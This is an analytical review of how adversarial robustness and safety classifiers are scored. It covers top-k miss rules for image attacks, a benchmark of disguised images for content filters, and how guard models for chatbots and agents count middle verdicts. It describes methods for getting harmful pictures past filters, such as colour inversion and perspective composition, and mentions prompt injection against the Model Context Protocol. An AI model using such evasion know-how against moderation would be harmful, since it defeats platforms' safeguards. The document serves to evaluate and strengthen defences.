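Some defences try to undo an attack after it has happened. Lin, Ahmadi and Jiang (2019), in *Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, average a network's outputs over many points close to the input. They argue that a network divides the space of possible images into very many tiny regions, most of which contain no training example, and that an attack can move an image into a region where the output is arbitrary. Averaging includes the outputs of neighbouring regions. On ImageNet, they report that the method defended against over 95% of adversarial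 samples and reduced accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1%.

A figure like this is hard to interpret without knowing the success rule, which can apply at two points in the test. If the tester keeps only altered images whose true label has left the top five, the attack must push that label further down the ranking than a top-1 attack would, which makes the test harder for the defence. If the tester then counts an image as defended once its true label is back in the top five, the test becomes easier. The phrase "tested under a top-5 miss rule" could refer to either use of the rule or both.

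An experiment in the earlier physical-world study by Kurakin and colleagues shows how much the scoring can matter. For each attack setting, they selected 102 altered images that the network confidently misclassified, nearly all with the true label outside its top five. They then printed the images, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. Printing and photographing disturbed the attacker's fine adjustments, and so acted as an accidental defence.

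| Attack before printing | True label first in the photograph | True label in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 16 | 5.1% | 39.4% |
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 14.6% | 70.8% |
| Many steps, away from the true label, ε = 16 | 60.0% | 87.8% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely label, ε = 16 | 87.5% | 97.9% |

In the second row, the "defence" worked on about one image in seven under the top-1 rule and on more than two-thirds under the top-5 rule. A filter that acts on its first guess would not have benefited from most of the recoveries counted under the top-5 rule.

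The many-step attacks also survived printing and photographing less well than FGSM, although they were generally stronger on the original files. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that they rely on finer adjustments, which this process destroys more easily. Averaging might destroy those adjustments too. Lin and colleagues say the attacker has complete knowledge of the target network, but they define that network as an unmodified VGG16, without the averaging. An attacker who knew about the averaging could optimise against the averaged output instead, so the 95% figure does not show robustness to such an attacker.

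### What an average rank shows and hides

A tester can avoid choosing k by recording the true label's rank for each image. Zhang and colleagues call this the interest class rank and recommend it because this one number determines whether the attack succeeded at any k.

The true label's rank can reveal differences that top-1 success misses. Zhang and colleagues made altered images with ResNet-50 and tried them on ResNet-152, which the attack had not used. The margin, cross-entropy and relative cross-entropy objectives all had top-1 success rates between 85% and 86%, but the true label's average rank was 24 for margin, 61 for cross-entropy and 145 for relative cross-entropy. In a separate test on ResNet-50, adding random noise to altered images cut the average rank from 753 to 71 for cross-entropy and from 1,000 to 201 for relative cross-entropy.

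The ambiguity over whether ranks start at 0 or 1 also affects averages. Zhang and colleagues report an average rank of 1,000 out of 1,000 labels, which is possible only if the top label has rank 1. But they also say their attack succeeds on every image when k is set to its maximum. That is impossible if success means a rank greater than k, since every label is in the top 1,000.

Zhang and Wu's average ranks for the true label must count the top position as 0. In their longer C&W run, the true label was never first, and it was outside the top three on 28.1% of images, outside the top five on 13.0% and outside the top ten on 3.9%. If the ranks started at 1, those shares would imply an average above 3, but the table gives 2.6. Counted from 1, as Zhang and colleagues do, the average would be 3.6.

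A difference of one place in the true label's rank hardly affects an average rank of 400, but it can greatly change top-k accuracy when k is small. In Yan and colleagues' PGD test, a tester who confused the two conventions could report the top-1 accuracy of 46.62% as top-2 accuracy, or the reverse, and be off by 25 percentage points.

A larger problem is that averaging the ranks loses the information that made them useful. An image whose true label has rank r is a successful attack for k = 1, 2, …, r − 1, which is r − 1 different rules. Averaging over images gives

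average rank = 1 + sum of the attack success rates for k = 1 to C − 1,

where C is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the average adds up 999 success rates with equal weight. The rates for k = 1 to 5 can contribute at most 5 to a total that may reach 1,000, although these are the values of k that people are most likely to use.

Suppose one attack always moves the true label to 11th place, while another puts it second on 90% of images and 901st on the rest. Under the top-5 miss rule, the first attack succeeds on every image and the second on only 10%, even though the second looks much stronger by average rank (about 92, compared with 11).

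Zhang and Wu's table shows a similar pattern. In the shorter C&W run, the true label has an average rank of 20.4, but it is in the top five on just over half of the images. The median rank would show that a typical image is much closer to being classified correctly than the average suggests, and a curve of success rates over all k would show the whole distribution.

### Attacks built for the top k

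Zhang and Wu later designed attacks that control several places in the ranking. Their ordered top-k attack succeeds only if the k highest-ranked labels are k wrong labels in the order the attacker chose. Unlike the relaxed targeted rule, this goal becomes harder to meet as k grows, because the attacker must control all k places.

They tried two objectives. The simpler one extends the C&W penalty to all k places. The other, which they call adversarial distillation, sets the attacker's desired probability for every label, with the chosen labels on top and the rest far below, and brings the network's output as close as possible to those probabilities. The results for random targets on ResNet-50 were as follows.

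| Places to fill | Steps | Extended C&W | Adversarial distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 29.3% | 80.7% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 64.5% | 98.4% |

With 1,000 steps, the distillation attack needed an average change of 0.47 to control the top label and 1.35 to control the top five. Filling the top five with wrong labels also pushes the true label out, so 1.35 is an upper estimate of the average change needed for a top-5 miss. The top-5 rule may make this network somewhat harder to attack, but the extra protection is small compared with the 87% top-5 accuracy in the C&W test.

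Targets with low original scores were also harder to reach. With 30 steps and five places to fill, distillation succeeded on 99.9% of images when the targets were the five wrong labels with the highest original scores, and on 68.6% when they were the five with the lowest.

Neither method worked well with 20 or more places, but an ordered attack is stricter than necessary for testing a top-k miss. A miss only requires pushing the true label out of the top k, whichever labels replace it, so these results don't show that the true label is safe in the top 20. In the earlier table, MI-FGSM pushed it out of the top 100 on about two-thirds of images.

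Both of these attacks use the network's internal workings, but *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker can only submit images and read the probabilities of all the labels. Its untargeted attack uses the kind of top-k objective given above, with probabilities as the scores. The attack tries small random changes to learn which direction helps, moves until k wrong labels outrank the true one, and then searches along the boundary for a smaller change that still works.

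They compared it with Square Attack, an older method they adapted to the same objective. The table gives success rates after 30,000 queries on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly.

| k | GSBA, size up to 1 | Square, size up to 1 | GSBA, size up to 4 | Square, size up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9% | 76.1% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 55.4% | 100% | 98.9% |
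| 3 | 67.8% | 44.5% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| 4 | 61.3% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 95.1% |

For changes of size 1, moving from top-1 to top-4 raises robust accuracy from 24% to 70% under Square Attack, but only from 12% to 39% under GSBA. Both attacks optimise for the success rule being tested, so a suitable objective is not enough if the search is weak. Square Attack, the weaker of the two, falls further behind as k grows, which makes the relaxed rule look more protective than it is. At size 4, the attacks differ little under the top-4 rule, because robust accuracy is below 5% for both.

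### Images with several true labels

When an image has several correct labels, such as "person" and "dog", Reza and colleagues' printed definition of untargeted success can differ from the criterion their attack optimises. Under the printed definition, an attack succeeds if at least one true label falls outside the top k. But the quantity the attack maximises becomes positive only when k wrong labels outrank every true label, which leaves no true label in the top k. The two criteria agree when the image has only one true label.

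If a picture breaks a filter's rules on both weapons and drugs, and the filter blocks when either label is on its list, an attacker has to remove both labels to get the picture through. Counting the loss of one label as a success would make the filter look weaker than it is. But if moderators need the complete list of violations, losing even one label is a failure.

Reza and colleagues' multi-label experiments avoid this ambiguity because they are targeted, meaning that the attacker must replace the whole top k with a chosen set of wrong labels, in any order. For each k, the experiments used 100 pictures from PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 kinds of object, and a network that predicts several labels. With k = 2, a maximum perturbation size of 4 and 40,000 queries, GSBA succeeded on 83% of pictures when the targets were the two wrong labels with the highest original scores, and on 53% when they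 were the two with the lowest. The adapted Square Attack succeeded on 66% and 3%. A tester who ran only Square Attack on the harder targets could have concluded that the network was almost immune.

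## A benchmark of disguised images for content filters

Most of the attacks described so far change a picture so little that a person would hardly notice. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a content filter can change it more, because it only has to stay recognisable to the people who will look at it. Stimberg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google Research and Google Ads Safety built their benchmark with this attacker in mind. It contains 22 ways of disguising a picture, similar to ones they had seen people use against Google's own image filters. They also report top-3 and top-5 scores, so their results show how the top-k miss rule affects scores on a task that resembles filtering.

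### The disguises

Some disguises change the picture's colours, for example by inverting them in every other stripe. Others rotate or warp the picture, cover it with icons or text, use a neural network to repaint it in the style of a classical painting, or paste a shrunken copy of it into an unrelated photograph. Each disguise has settings, such as stripe width, that vary randomly from picture to picture within a fixed range.

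To choose these ranges, Stimberg and colleagues searched for the settings that most reduced the accuracy of one network, a Big Transfer (BiT) model. They then looked at 50 examples and accepted the settings if no more than two pictures had become unrecognisable. The results below include the same BiT model, and its low scores may partly reflect this tuning.

Researchers may train on 19 of the disguises. The other three are held out, to test how a model copes with disguises it hasn't seen:

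- *Colour pattern overlay* turns the picture grey and lays a coloured, nearly opaque pattern over it.
- *Low-contrast triangles* uses triangles to divide the picture into three areas and lowers the contrast by a different amount in each.
- *Perspective composition* fits the picture into a photograph, for example on the screen of a phone or in a window.

A ResNet-50 trained on 19 of the 22 disguises scored between 81% and 94% on each of those 19, but it classified only 5.4% of pictures correctly under all three held-out disguises.

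### From 1,000 labels to one score

The 16 super-classes come from an experiment on human vision. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, showed volunteers a distorted picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to click on one of 16 icons, such as a dog, a boat or a knife. Stimberg and colleagues adopted these categories because even people struggle to tell more than 100 breeds of dog apart, let alone in disguise. In their benchmark the categories stand in for a platform's content policies. The scoring works as follows:

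1. Take the ImageNet validation pictures whose labels belong to one of the 16 super-classes, and drop the rest.
2. Make three copies of each picture, one with each held-out disguise.
3. Run the model on every copy to get probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet labels.
4. For each super-class, average the probabilities of its member labels, then rank the 16 averages.
5. Count a picture as correct only if the right super-class comes first for all three copies. For the top-k version, it has to be among the first k for all three.
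6. Work out the accuracy within each super-class, and average the 16 results.

Step 4 can produce odd rankings. Suppose a network gives the 109 dog breeds a combined probability of 80% and gives "cleaver", a super-class with a single label, 1%. "Cleaver" ranks first because its average is 1%, while the average for "dog" is 0.7%. Geirhos and colleagues summed the probabilities instead, which would put "dog" far ahead.

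Averaging the probabilities makes some sense because it matches step 6, where each super-class has equal weight in the final score, as if a random picture were just as likely to show a cleaver as a dog. ImageNet has 109 times as many dog labels as cleaver labels, and if the network's probabilities are accurate, dividing by the number of labels corrects for this imbalance. If every picture counts equally instead, adding the probabilities is the better method.

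### Scores with one, three and five guesses

Stimberg and colleagues tested 38 ready-made models and reported top-k results for the best model in each of five families. None of these five models had been trained on the benchmark's disguises. The table shows their worst-case accuracy over the three held-out disguises.

| Model | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B8 | 61.9% | 76.6% | 83.1% |
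| CLIP ViT-L14 | 55.5% | 79.1% | 87.6% |
| ConvNeXt-XLarge | 53.4% | 71.6% | 79.8% |
| BiT-M ResNet-152x4 | 22.7% | 42.7% | 55.1% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 8.4% | 24.0% | 36.6% |

ViT-B8 is a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a grid of small patches. CLIP, from OpenAI, was trained on pictures and captions from the web, and classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of each label. With five guesses instead of one, CLIP gains 32 points and overtakes ViT-B8, which gains 21. Inception-ResNet, at the bottom of the table, scores 36.6%, only slightly better than the 31.25% that a fixed list of five labels would score.

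The change at the top depends on a single disguise, as the separate results for the two leading models show.

| Disguise | ViT-B8, top-1 | CLIP, top-1 | ViT-B8, top-5 | CLIP, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour pattern overlay | 86.6% | 76.8% | 96.2% | 93.2% |
| Low-contrast triangles | 89.3% | 70.6% | 97.9% | 94.4% |
| Perspective composition | 71.5% | 82.2% | 86.3% | 98.2% |

ViT-B8 is ahead on the first two disguises at both values of k. At top-5 it misses 3.8% of pictures under the first and 2.1% under the second, so it must get at least 94.1% right under both, while CLIP can get at most 93.2%. If the benchmark had used only those two disguises, ViT-B8 would have stayed in first place. The third disguise, perspective composition, reverses the order. A worst-case score can't be higher than the score on the hardest disguise, so ViT-B8 can score at most 86.3% at top-5, while CLIP scores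 87.6% over all three.

CLIP may have had an unfair advantage on perspective composition. Stimberg and colleagues note that these images look more natural than the other two kinds, and that CLIP's training data might have included similar ones. Photographs of phone screens, for example, are common on the web. *LAION-C* (2025) makes a similar point about ImageNet-C, an older robustness test whose distortions already occur in web-scale training data, and proposes six artificial distortions that are very unlikely to appear there. A disguise that is common in a model's training data is a poor test of how the model will handle a new one, so CLIP's lead at top-5 is weak evidence that it would make the better filter.

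### What the extra guesses cost

Stimberg and colleagues consider top-5 scoring a workable defence only where over-triggering is not a concern. They don't report how much it increases false positives, but readers can calculate the increase from the accuracies they give.

Suppose a filter flags each picture for the k policies that the model ranks highest. As derived earlier, the mean false-positive rate per policy is (k − R)/(C − 1), where R is the top-k accuracy and C is the number of policies, here 16. The formula assumes that every policy is broken equally often, which holds here because the super-classes are weighted equally. R has to be the accuracy under a single disguise, because worst-case accuracy combines three different copies of each picture.

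For example, under the colour pattern overlay, CLIP's top-5 accuracy is 93.2%, so the mean rate is (5 − 0.932)/15, or 27.1%. Its top-1 accuracy is 76.8%, so the mean rate for top-1 is (1 − 0.768)/15, or 1.5%. The same steps give the other rows.

| Disguise | False-positive rate at top-1 | False-positive rate at top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 26.7% |
| Colour pattern overlay | 1.5% | 27.1% |
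| Low-contrast triangles | 2.0% | 27.0% |
| Perspective composition | 1.2% | 26.8% |

The worst-case score gives an upper limit for the rates in the top-1 column. CLIP's accuracy under any one of the three disguises must be at least 55.5%, so its false-positive rate can't be above 0.445/15, or 3.0%. All of these rates are calculated from the published accuracies; Stimberg and colleagues don't report them.

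Averaged over the three disguises, moving from top-1 to top-5 adds about 20 false flags for every additional correct one. A top-5 rule would also add false flags on undisguised pictures, where it could add few correct ones because ViT-B8's top prediction is already right on 99.1% of them. That accuracy corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.06%, which a top-5 rule would raise to 26.7% here too.

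The result for one policy can also be much worse than the mean. In the same study, one training disguise shrinks and skews the picture against a black background, and a ResNet-50 misclassified many of the disguised pictures as clocks, perhaps because they looked like a clock on a wall. Another disguise, which covers pictures in textures, some of them grey, led the same network to misclassify pictures as elephants. In a filter, such false alarms would be concentrated in one or two policies.

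Two other results from the study suggest ways to catch more disguised pictures with fewer false positives. To estimate how high a score could realistically go, Stimberg and colleagues counted a picture as correctly classified if the first guess of either ViT-B8 or CLIP was the right super-class. The worst-case score was 80.4%, slightly better than CLIP's 79.1% at top-3. A real filter could do the same by flagging both models' first guesses. It would raise at most two flags per picture, so its false-positive rate would be no more than 8%, compared with about 14% for CLIP at top-3.

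The other way is better training. Training ViT-B16, a smaller vision transformer, on the 19 permitted disguises as well as ordinary pictures raised its worst-case top-1 accuracy from 30.7% to 57.7%. This 27-point gain is close to the 32 points CLIP gained from four extra guesses, and it requires no additional flags. But almost all of it came from the colour pattern and the triangles. Accuracy under perspective composition rose only from 64.6% to 66.8%.

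### How much the weighting matters

Stimberg and colleagues also rescored the models with every picture counting equally. Dogs make up 53% of the pictures and birds another 24%, so these two categories largely determine the new scores. Both columns give worst-case accuracy at top-1.

| Model | Super-classes count equally | Pictures count equally |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B8 | 61.9% | 59.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L14 | 55.5% | 28.8% |
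| ConvNeXt-XLarge | 53.4% | 59.3% |
| BiT-M ResNet-152x4 | 22.7% | 31.7% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 8.4% | 5.9% |

CLIP loses 27 points and drops from second place to fourth. Its unweighted top-1 score is 28.8% and its weighted top-5 score is 87.6%, so a reader who saw only these two scores might think they came from different models.

Stimberg and colleagues suggest that CLIP does badly on one of the largest categories. CLIP's two scores show that it classified at most 39% of the dogs correctly under all three disguises. If its accuracy were the same on each of the other 15 categories, the figure for dogs would be about 2%.

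The same gap appears on undisguised pictures, where CLIP scores 88.0% with weighting and 56.6% without, so the disguises can't fully explain it. The averaging in step 4 is a more likely cause than a real failure to recognise so many ordinary photographs of dogs and birds, especially as CLIP's weighted top-5 accuracy on undisguised pictures is 99.4%. If CLIP spreads a little probability over many labels, a category with one label can easily score higher than one with 109.

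This would also account for some of CLIP's improvement at top-5. Allowing five guesses raises its score by 11 points even on undisguised pictures, while ViT-B8 gains less than one. The extra guesses may therefore compensate for a quirk of the scoring as well as for the disguises. Ranking the super-classes by total probability would test this. That ranking would also be fairer to CLIP in the unweighted comparison, which changes how much each picture counts but still uses a ranking method designed for equal categories.

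The right weighting depends on the filter. Equal weights suit a platform that cares equally about each policy, while unweighted scores estimate the share of harmful pictures that a filter catches. That estimate is only useful if the test pictures have a similar mix to the platform's, and ImageNet's mix, which includes 109 breeds of dog, doesn't.

### Harmless pictures, determined attackers and real content

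Every picture in the test belongs to one of the 16 super-classes, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms on harmless pictures. The calculated 27% is only the rate at which a top-5 filter flags pictures that break one policy as breaking another. It excludes harmless pictures, all of which such a filter would flag.

The lack of harmless pictures also makes the top-1 score more lenient than it looks. Volunteers in the vision experiment had to click on one of the 16 icons, and the benchmark similarly limits the models to 16 super-classes by ignoring their probabilities for the other 793 labels. If a model gives a disguised dog a 90% probability of being a shower curtain, a real filter would probably let the picture through, but the benchmark still counts it as correct as long as "dog" ranks above the other 15 super-classes.

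ImageNet could fill part of this gap. Its 793 unused labels cover nearly 40,000 validation pictures, which could stand in for harmless uploads. A tester could set a score threshold that flags 1% of these harmless pictures, then count how many disguised pictures from the 16 super-classes score above it. Some unused labels, such as wolves, would be hard to separate from the "harmful" dogs, but real filters face borderline cases too.

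The disguises are also fixed in advance. Stimberg and colleagues left out any that depend on a model's output so that everyone could test on the same pictures. A real attacker can upload a picture, see whether the filter blocks it, and try again with a different pattern or a wider stripe, so 87.6% probably overestimates what CLIP would catch from such an attacker.

ImageNet objects are convenient stand-ins for harmful content because researchers can share them freely, but they are easier to define. Whether a picture shows a bottle doesn't depend on context, while a picture of a knife may be an advertisement or a threat. Some posts are harmful only because of the words that accompany the picture. Each ImageNet picture also has just one label, while a real post can break several policies.

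The five models in the tables date from 2023 or earlier, and there appear to be no published results for newer models on this benchmark. Other researchers have since tested filters on pictures that are actually harmful. *UnsafeBench* (2024) covers both real-world and AI-generated images. Under adversarial attack, conventional safety classifiers had robust accuracies of 30% to 51% on the real-world images and 29% to 44% on the AI-generated ones. Classifiers built on large vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, were the most robust.

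*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial filters from OpenAI, Amazon and Google and found that simple changes such as inverting the colours got some harmful pictures past all three. It counted any "unsafe" verdict as a catch, whichever category the filter chose, which suits a platform that blocks every unsafe category. However, it tested only pictures that the filter had flagged before the change, so its success rates don't measure how often the filters block harmless pictures.

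## How safety classifiers for language models count intermediate verdicts

A guard model is a classifier, usually itself a language model, that labels a chatbot's prompts or responses safe or unsafe. The operator can block whatever is labeled unsafe. Many guards also assign a category of harm, such as "violent" or "copyright violation". Some have a middle verdict for text whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the platform's rules.

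Evaluations of guards rarely, if ever, credit a guard for ranking the true harm category in its top k. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports "Detection@K", the share of harmful responses that a guard flags within the first K sentences, but this K counts sentences, not ranked categories.

Testing a guard raises the same question as top-k scoring, which is whether to count a nearly right answer as correct. A guard may block a prompt under the wrong category, return an intermediate verdict or pass the prompt to a person. Testers have to decide whether each of these counts as a catch, and their decision can affect the results more than the choice of guard does.

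### The right block for the wrong reason

If a safety classifier labels a fraudulent message "violent", a filter that blocks every harmful category still stops the message. This mistake counts as an error in category accuracy but not in the miss rate.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of score in *SinoGlyphBench*. They asked 12 language models to moderate Chinese posts, first in their original form and then with some characters visually disguised. The models chose among four labels. "Hostile" (attacks on a social group) and "abusive" (attacks on individuals) count as harmful, while "benign" and "context-dependent" count as non-harmful. Four-way accuracy counts all four answers below as wrong, but only two of them make a filter act wrongly.

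| True label | Model's answer | Result for a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Abusive | Correct block |
| Hostile | Context-dependent | Miss |
| Context-dependent | Abusive | False alarm |
| Benign | Context-dependent | Correct pass |

The disguises lowered four-way accuracy by 5.0 points and raised the miss rate by 6.1 points and the false-positive rate by 4.7. Readers couldn't tell from accuracy alone that both kinds of error increased. Accuracy also depends on labels that people find hard to agree on. Before the annotators reconciled their differences, their agreement was 0.333 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues therefore treat accuracy as a diagnostic and give more weight to the two error rates.

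Under this scoring, an answer that a program could not parse counts as a miss if the post was harmful, but not as a false alarm if the post was harmless. This matches a filter that lets a post through when the guard fails.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's guard of that name, describes three ways to score a guard with several categories. The overall score counts a harmful prompt as caught whichever category the guard picks. The other two scores test one category at a time. One-versus-all treats everything outside that category as a negative example, including other kinds of harm. One-versus-benign drops the other kinds of harm from the test and uses only harmless text as negatives.

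An invented example shows how far the last two can differ. A test has 100 prompts about weapons, 100 about fraud and 800 harmless ones. The guard flags 90 of the weapons prompts as "weapons", but also 60 of the fraud prompts and 8 of the harmless ones.

| Scoring for "weapons" | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-all | 90% | 7.6% | 57% |
| One-versus-benign | 90% | 1.0% | 92% |

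One-versus-benign suits a filter that blocks weapons and fraud alike, because the 60 mislabelled fraud prompts do not affect what it blocks. But it would give the same result for a guard that labelled every harmful prompt "weapons". One-versus-all is better when categories lead to different actions, for instance if the platform sends people who write about self-harm to a helpline and suspends fraudsters' accounts.

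Some guards are good at blocking harmful prompts but poor at identifying the type of harm. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards, four of which also assign prompts to risk categories. The table gives F1 scores for the largest version of each. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| Guard | Safe or unsafe | Risk category |
|---|---|---|
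| PolyGuard-8B | 91.17% | 16.63% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.27% | 53.24% |
| GPTSafeGuard-20B | 86.96% | 62.25% |
| NemotronGuard-8B | 85.99% | 27.13% |

PolyGuard is the best of the four guards at deciding whether to block and the worst at identifying the category. Each guard has its own category list, so some of the low scores may reflect a mismatch with the benchmark's nine categories. Still, only the first column matters to an operator who blocks all nine.

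### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose scores

Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team, has three verdicts: "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team trained two versions of a classifier, one of which labeled text unsafe more readily than the other, and labeled the examples on which they disagreed "controversial". The middle verdict therefore marks text near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and switching between counting it as safe and counting it as unsafe is much like changing a threshold.

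Most benchmarks accept only "safe" or "unsafe", so the team scored the guard twice, counting "controversial" as unsafe under the strict mapping and as safe under the loose one. The table shows F1 scores on English prompts for the largest version (8 billion parameters) and for PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, the strongest competitor in the team's comparison.

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
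| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

The report gives Qwen3Guard's average as 90.0, three points ahead of PolyGuard. According to a footnote to the results, this average uses the better of two scores on each benchmark, which came from the loose mapping for the first two benchmarks and the strict mapping for the rest. With either mapping used throughout, the average is about 86 and PolyGuard is slightly ahead.

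The team's own ablation supports the same conclusion. They trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the middle verdict, and its seven scores average 85.8. The version with the middle verdict averages 85.6 under the strict mapping, 85.1 under the loose one and 89.4 with the better mapping for each benchmark. On these prompts, then, the third label raised the average only when the mapping could be chosen separately for each benchmark.

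There is a reasonable case for choosing the mapping separately for each benchmark. The benchmarks follow different policies, and the team notes that Aegis is strict about borderline prompts while OpenAI Moderation is permissive. An operator knows which policy applies and can pick the mapping that fits. The gaps on ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and Aegis are also 12 to 15 points, so a modest sample of labelled examples would probably have led to the same choices without the test results. But the comparison is still uneven because each competitor had one setting for all seven benchmarks. A fairer test would tune every guard's threshold to each policy on separate data, or hold every guard to one setting.

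The mapping matters much less for responses. On seven English benchmarks of chatbot responses, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averages 83.6 under the strict mapping and 82.4 under the loose one, both above the next-best guard's 79.9. But on RTP-LX, a set of prompts in 40 languages, its average falls from 85.0 under the strict mapping, the highest in the comparison, to 48.8 under the loose one, which would put it behind three of its seven competitors.

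### A middle verdict in the answer key

In Qwen3Guard's tests, only the guard had a middle verdict. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark whose correct labels include one too. It tests guards for AI agents, which act by calling tools such as an email program, and the guard must judge each call before it happens. Mou and colleagues trained a guard, TS-Guard, for this task and scored it in three ways. Strict and loose scoring apply the mapping to both the guard's verdicts and the correct labels. Exact scoring keeps all three labels and requires the guard's verdict to match the correct one.

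| Test set | Model | Strict F1 | Loose F1 | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | TS-Guard | 90.2% | 55.9% | 79.9% |
| AgentHarm | GPT-4o | 84.8% | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| ASB | TS-Guard | 94.8% | 77.4% | 86.6% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 63.0% | 51.6% | 54.9% |
| AgentDojo | TS-Guard | 86.2% | 68.3% | 81.1% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 56.6% | 79.1% | 55.5% |

The treatment of controversial calls changes how hard the test is. AgentHarm has 206 safe calls, 315 controversial ones and 210 unsafe ones. The strict mapping counts controversial calls as harmful, which makes 72% of all calls harmful. A guard that flagged every call would then have an F1 of 83.6%, just below GPT-4o's 84.8%. The loose mapping counts controversial calls as safe, so only 29% are harmful and the same guard would score 44.6%. A lower F1 under the loose mapping therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a guard is worse at recognising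 clearly unsafe calls.

On AgentHarm, TS-Guard's accuracy is given as 79.9% under exact matching but 64.8% under the loose mapping. A verdict that matches the correct label exactly still matches it after mapping, so loose accuracy can't be lower than exact accuracy. Either one of the figures is wrong or they come from different runs, which makes GPT-4o's lead under the loose mapping on this test set doubtful.

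The AgentDojo figures are consistent with each other, and the order of the two models clearly reverses on this test set. It contains 352 unsafe calls, 868 safe ones and no controversial ones, so the mapping affects only the models' own middle verdicts. The counts below follow from the published accuracy and recall.

| Model | Mapping | Unsafe calls caught (of 352) | Safe calls flagged (of 868) |
|---|---|---|---|
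| TS-Guard | Strict | 315 | 64 |
| TS-Guard | Loose | 186 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | Strict | 352 | 540 |
| GPT-4o | Loose | 349 | 181 |

"Controversial" evidently means something different for each model. TS-Guard gave this verdict to 129 unsafe calls and 57 safe ones, so the calls it marked this way were usually unsafe. GPT-4o gave it to 3 unsafe calls and 359 safe ones, so its "controversial" calls were almost always safe. Applying the same mapping to both models therefore favours one of them. The strict mapping, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, suits TS-Guard, while the loose mapping, which counts it as safe, suits GPT-4o.

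Exact scoring avoids the choice between counting intermediate verdicts as safe or unsafe, but it doesn't describe what a filter does. On AgentDojo, it marks all of these verdicts wrong, although an operator who blocks on "controversial" would have stopped the 129 unsafe calls that TS-Guard gave that label.

### Strict for severe harms, loose for borderline content

An operator can choose a mapping by weighing the harm that blocking on the middle verdict would prevent against the harmless inputs it would stop. For TS-Guard on AgentDojo, the strict mapping, which blocks on the middle verdict, is better even if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, because most of TS-Guard's middle verdicts were on unsafe calls. For GPT-4o, the strict mapping is better only if a miss is at least 120 times as bad as a false alarm.

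The case for the loose mapping is stronger in real traffic, where unsafe calls are rarer than the 29% in AgentDojo. If only one call in a thousand were unsafe and TS-Guard's error rates stayed the same, it would give its middle verdict to about 180 harmless calls for every harmful one.

Turning away 180 students and novelists to stop one attacker is easy to defend when a prompt may be a request for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. The same ratio is hard to defend for insults, political arguments or dark fiction, where a miss does limited damage and the people whose text the filter blocks may reasonably think it was acceptable. The "controversial" label is also less reliable for this kind of content, since it often marks text on which careful readers disagree.

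Because Qwen3Guard gives a category with each verdict, an operator could use the strict mapping for "violent" and the loose one for "politically sensitive topics". Category errors would then affect which prompts pass. A borderline weapons prompt labelled political would pass, for example, so an operator who mixes mappings needs the category scores as well as the overall ones.

Timing also matters when a guard checks a response while the chatbot is still writing it. Yu and colleagues built such a guard, with "uncertain" as its middle verdict. They say the strict mapping favours early intervention and the loose one fewer false positives. In their tests, the guard checks an average response 16 times, and a safe response counts as a false alarm if any check flags it. If the checks were independent, even a 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each one would add up to about 8% per response. Under the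 loose mapping, the guard can wait for the next sentence before deciding, but the user may already have read the sentence marked uncertain.

Yu and colleagues mainly use the strict mapping for their streaming tests, in which SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe ones. They give no figures for the loose mapping. When guards judged complete responses, SentGuard's average F1 was 88.7%, against 88.5% for Qwen3Guard. The evaluation protocol doesn't specify how Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts count. In the Qwen team's tests, switching the mapping changed the score by 1.1 points on BeaverTails and 6.3 on SafeRLHF, two of the same benchmarks, so the 0.2-point lead is little evidence that SentGuard is better.

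### Referring the decision to someone else

A guard can also refer difficult inputs to a person. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited a system of this kind that they had built. It screens text for prompt injection (instructions an attacker plants in material a language model will read) and allows, blocks or refers each text. Of 5,000 texts, 3,479 of which were malicious, it allowed 1,525, blocked 51 and referred 3,424 (68.5%).

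| What counts as flagged | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals and blocks | 94.77% | 11.70% |
| Blocks only | 0.80% | 1.51% |

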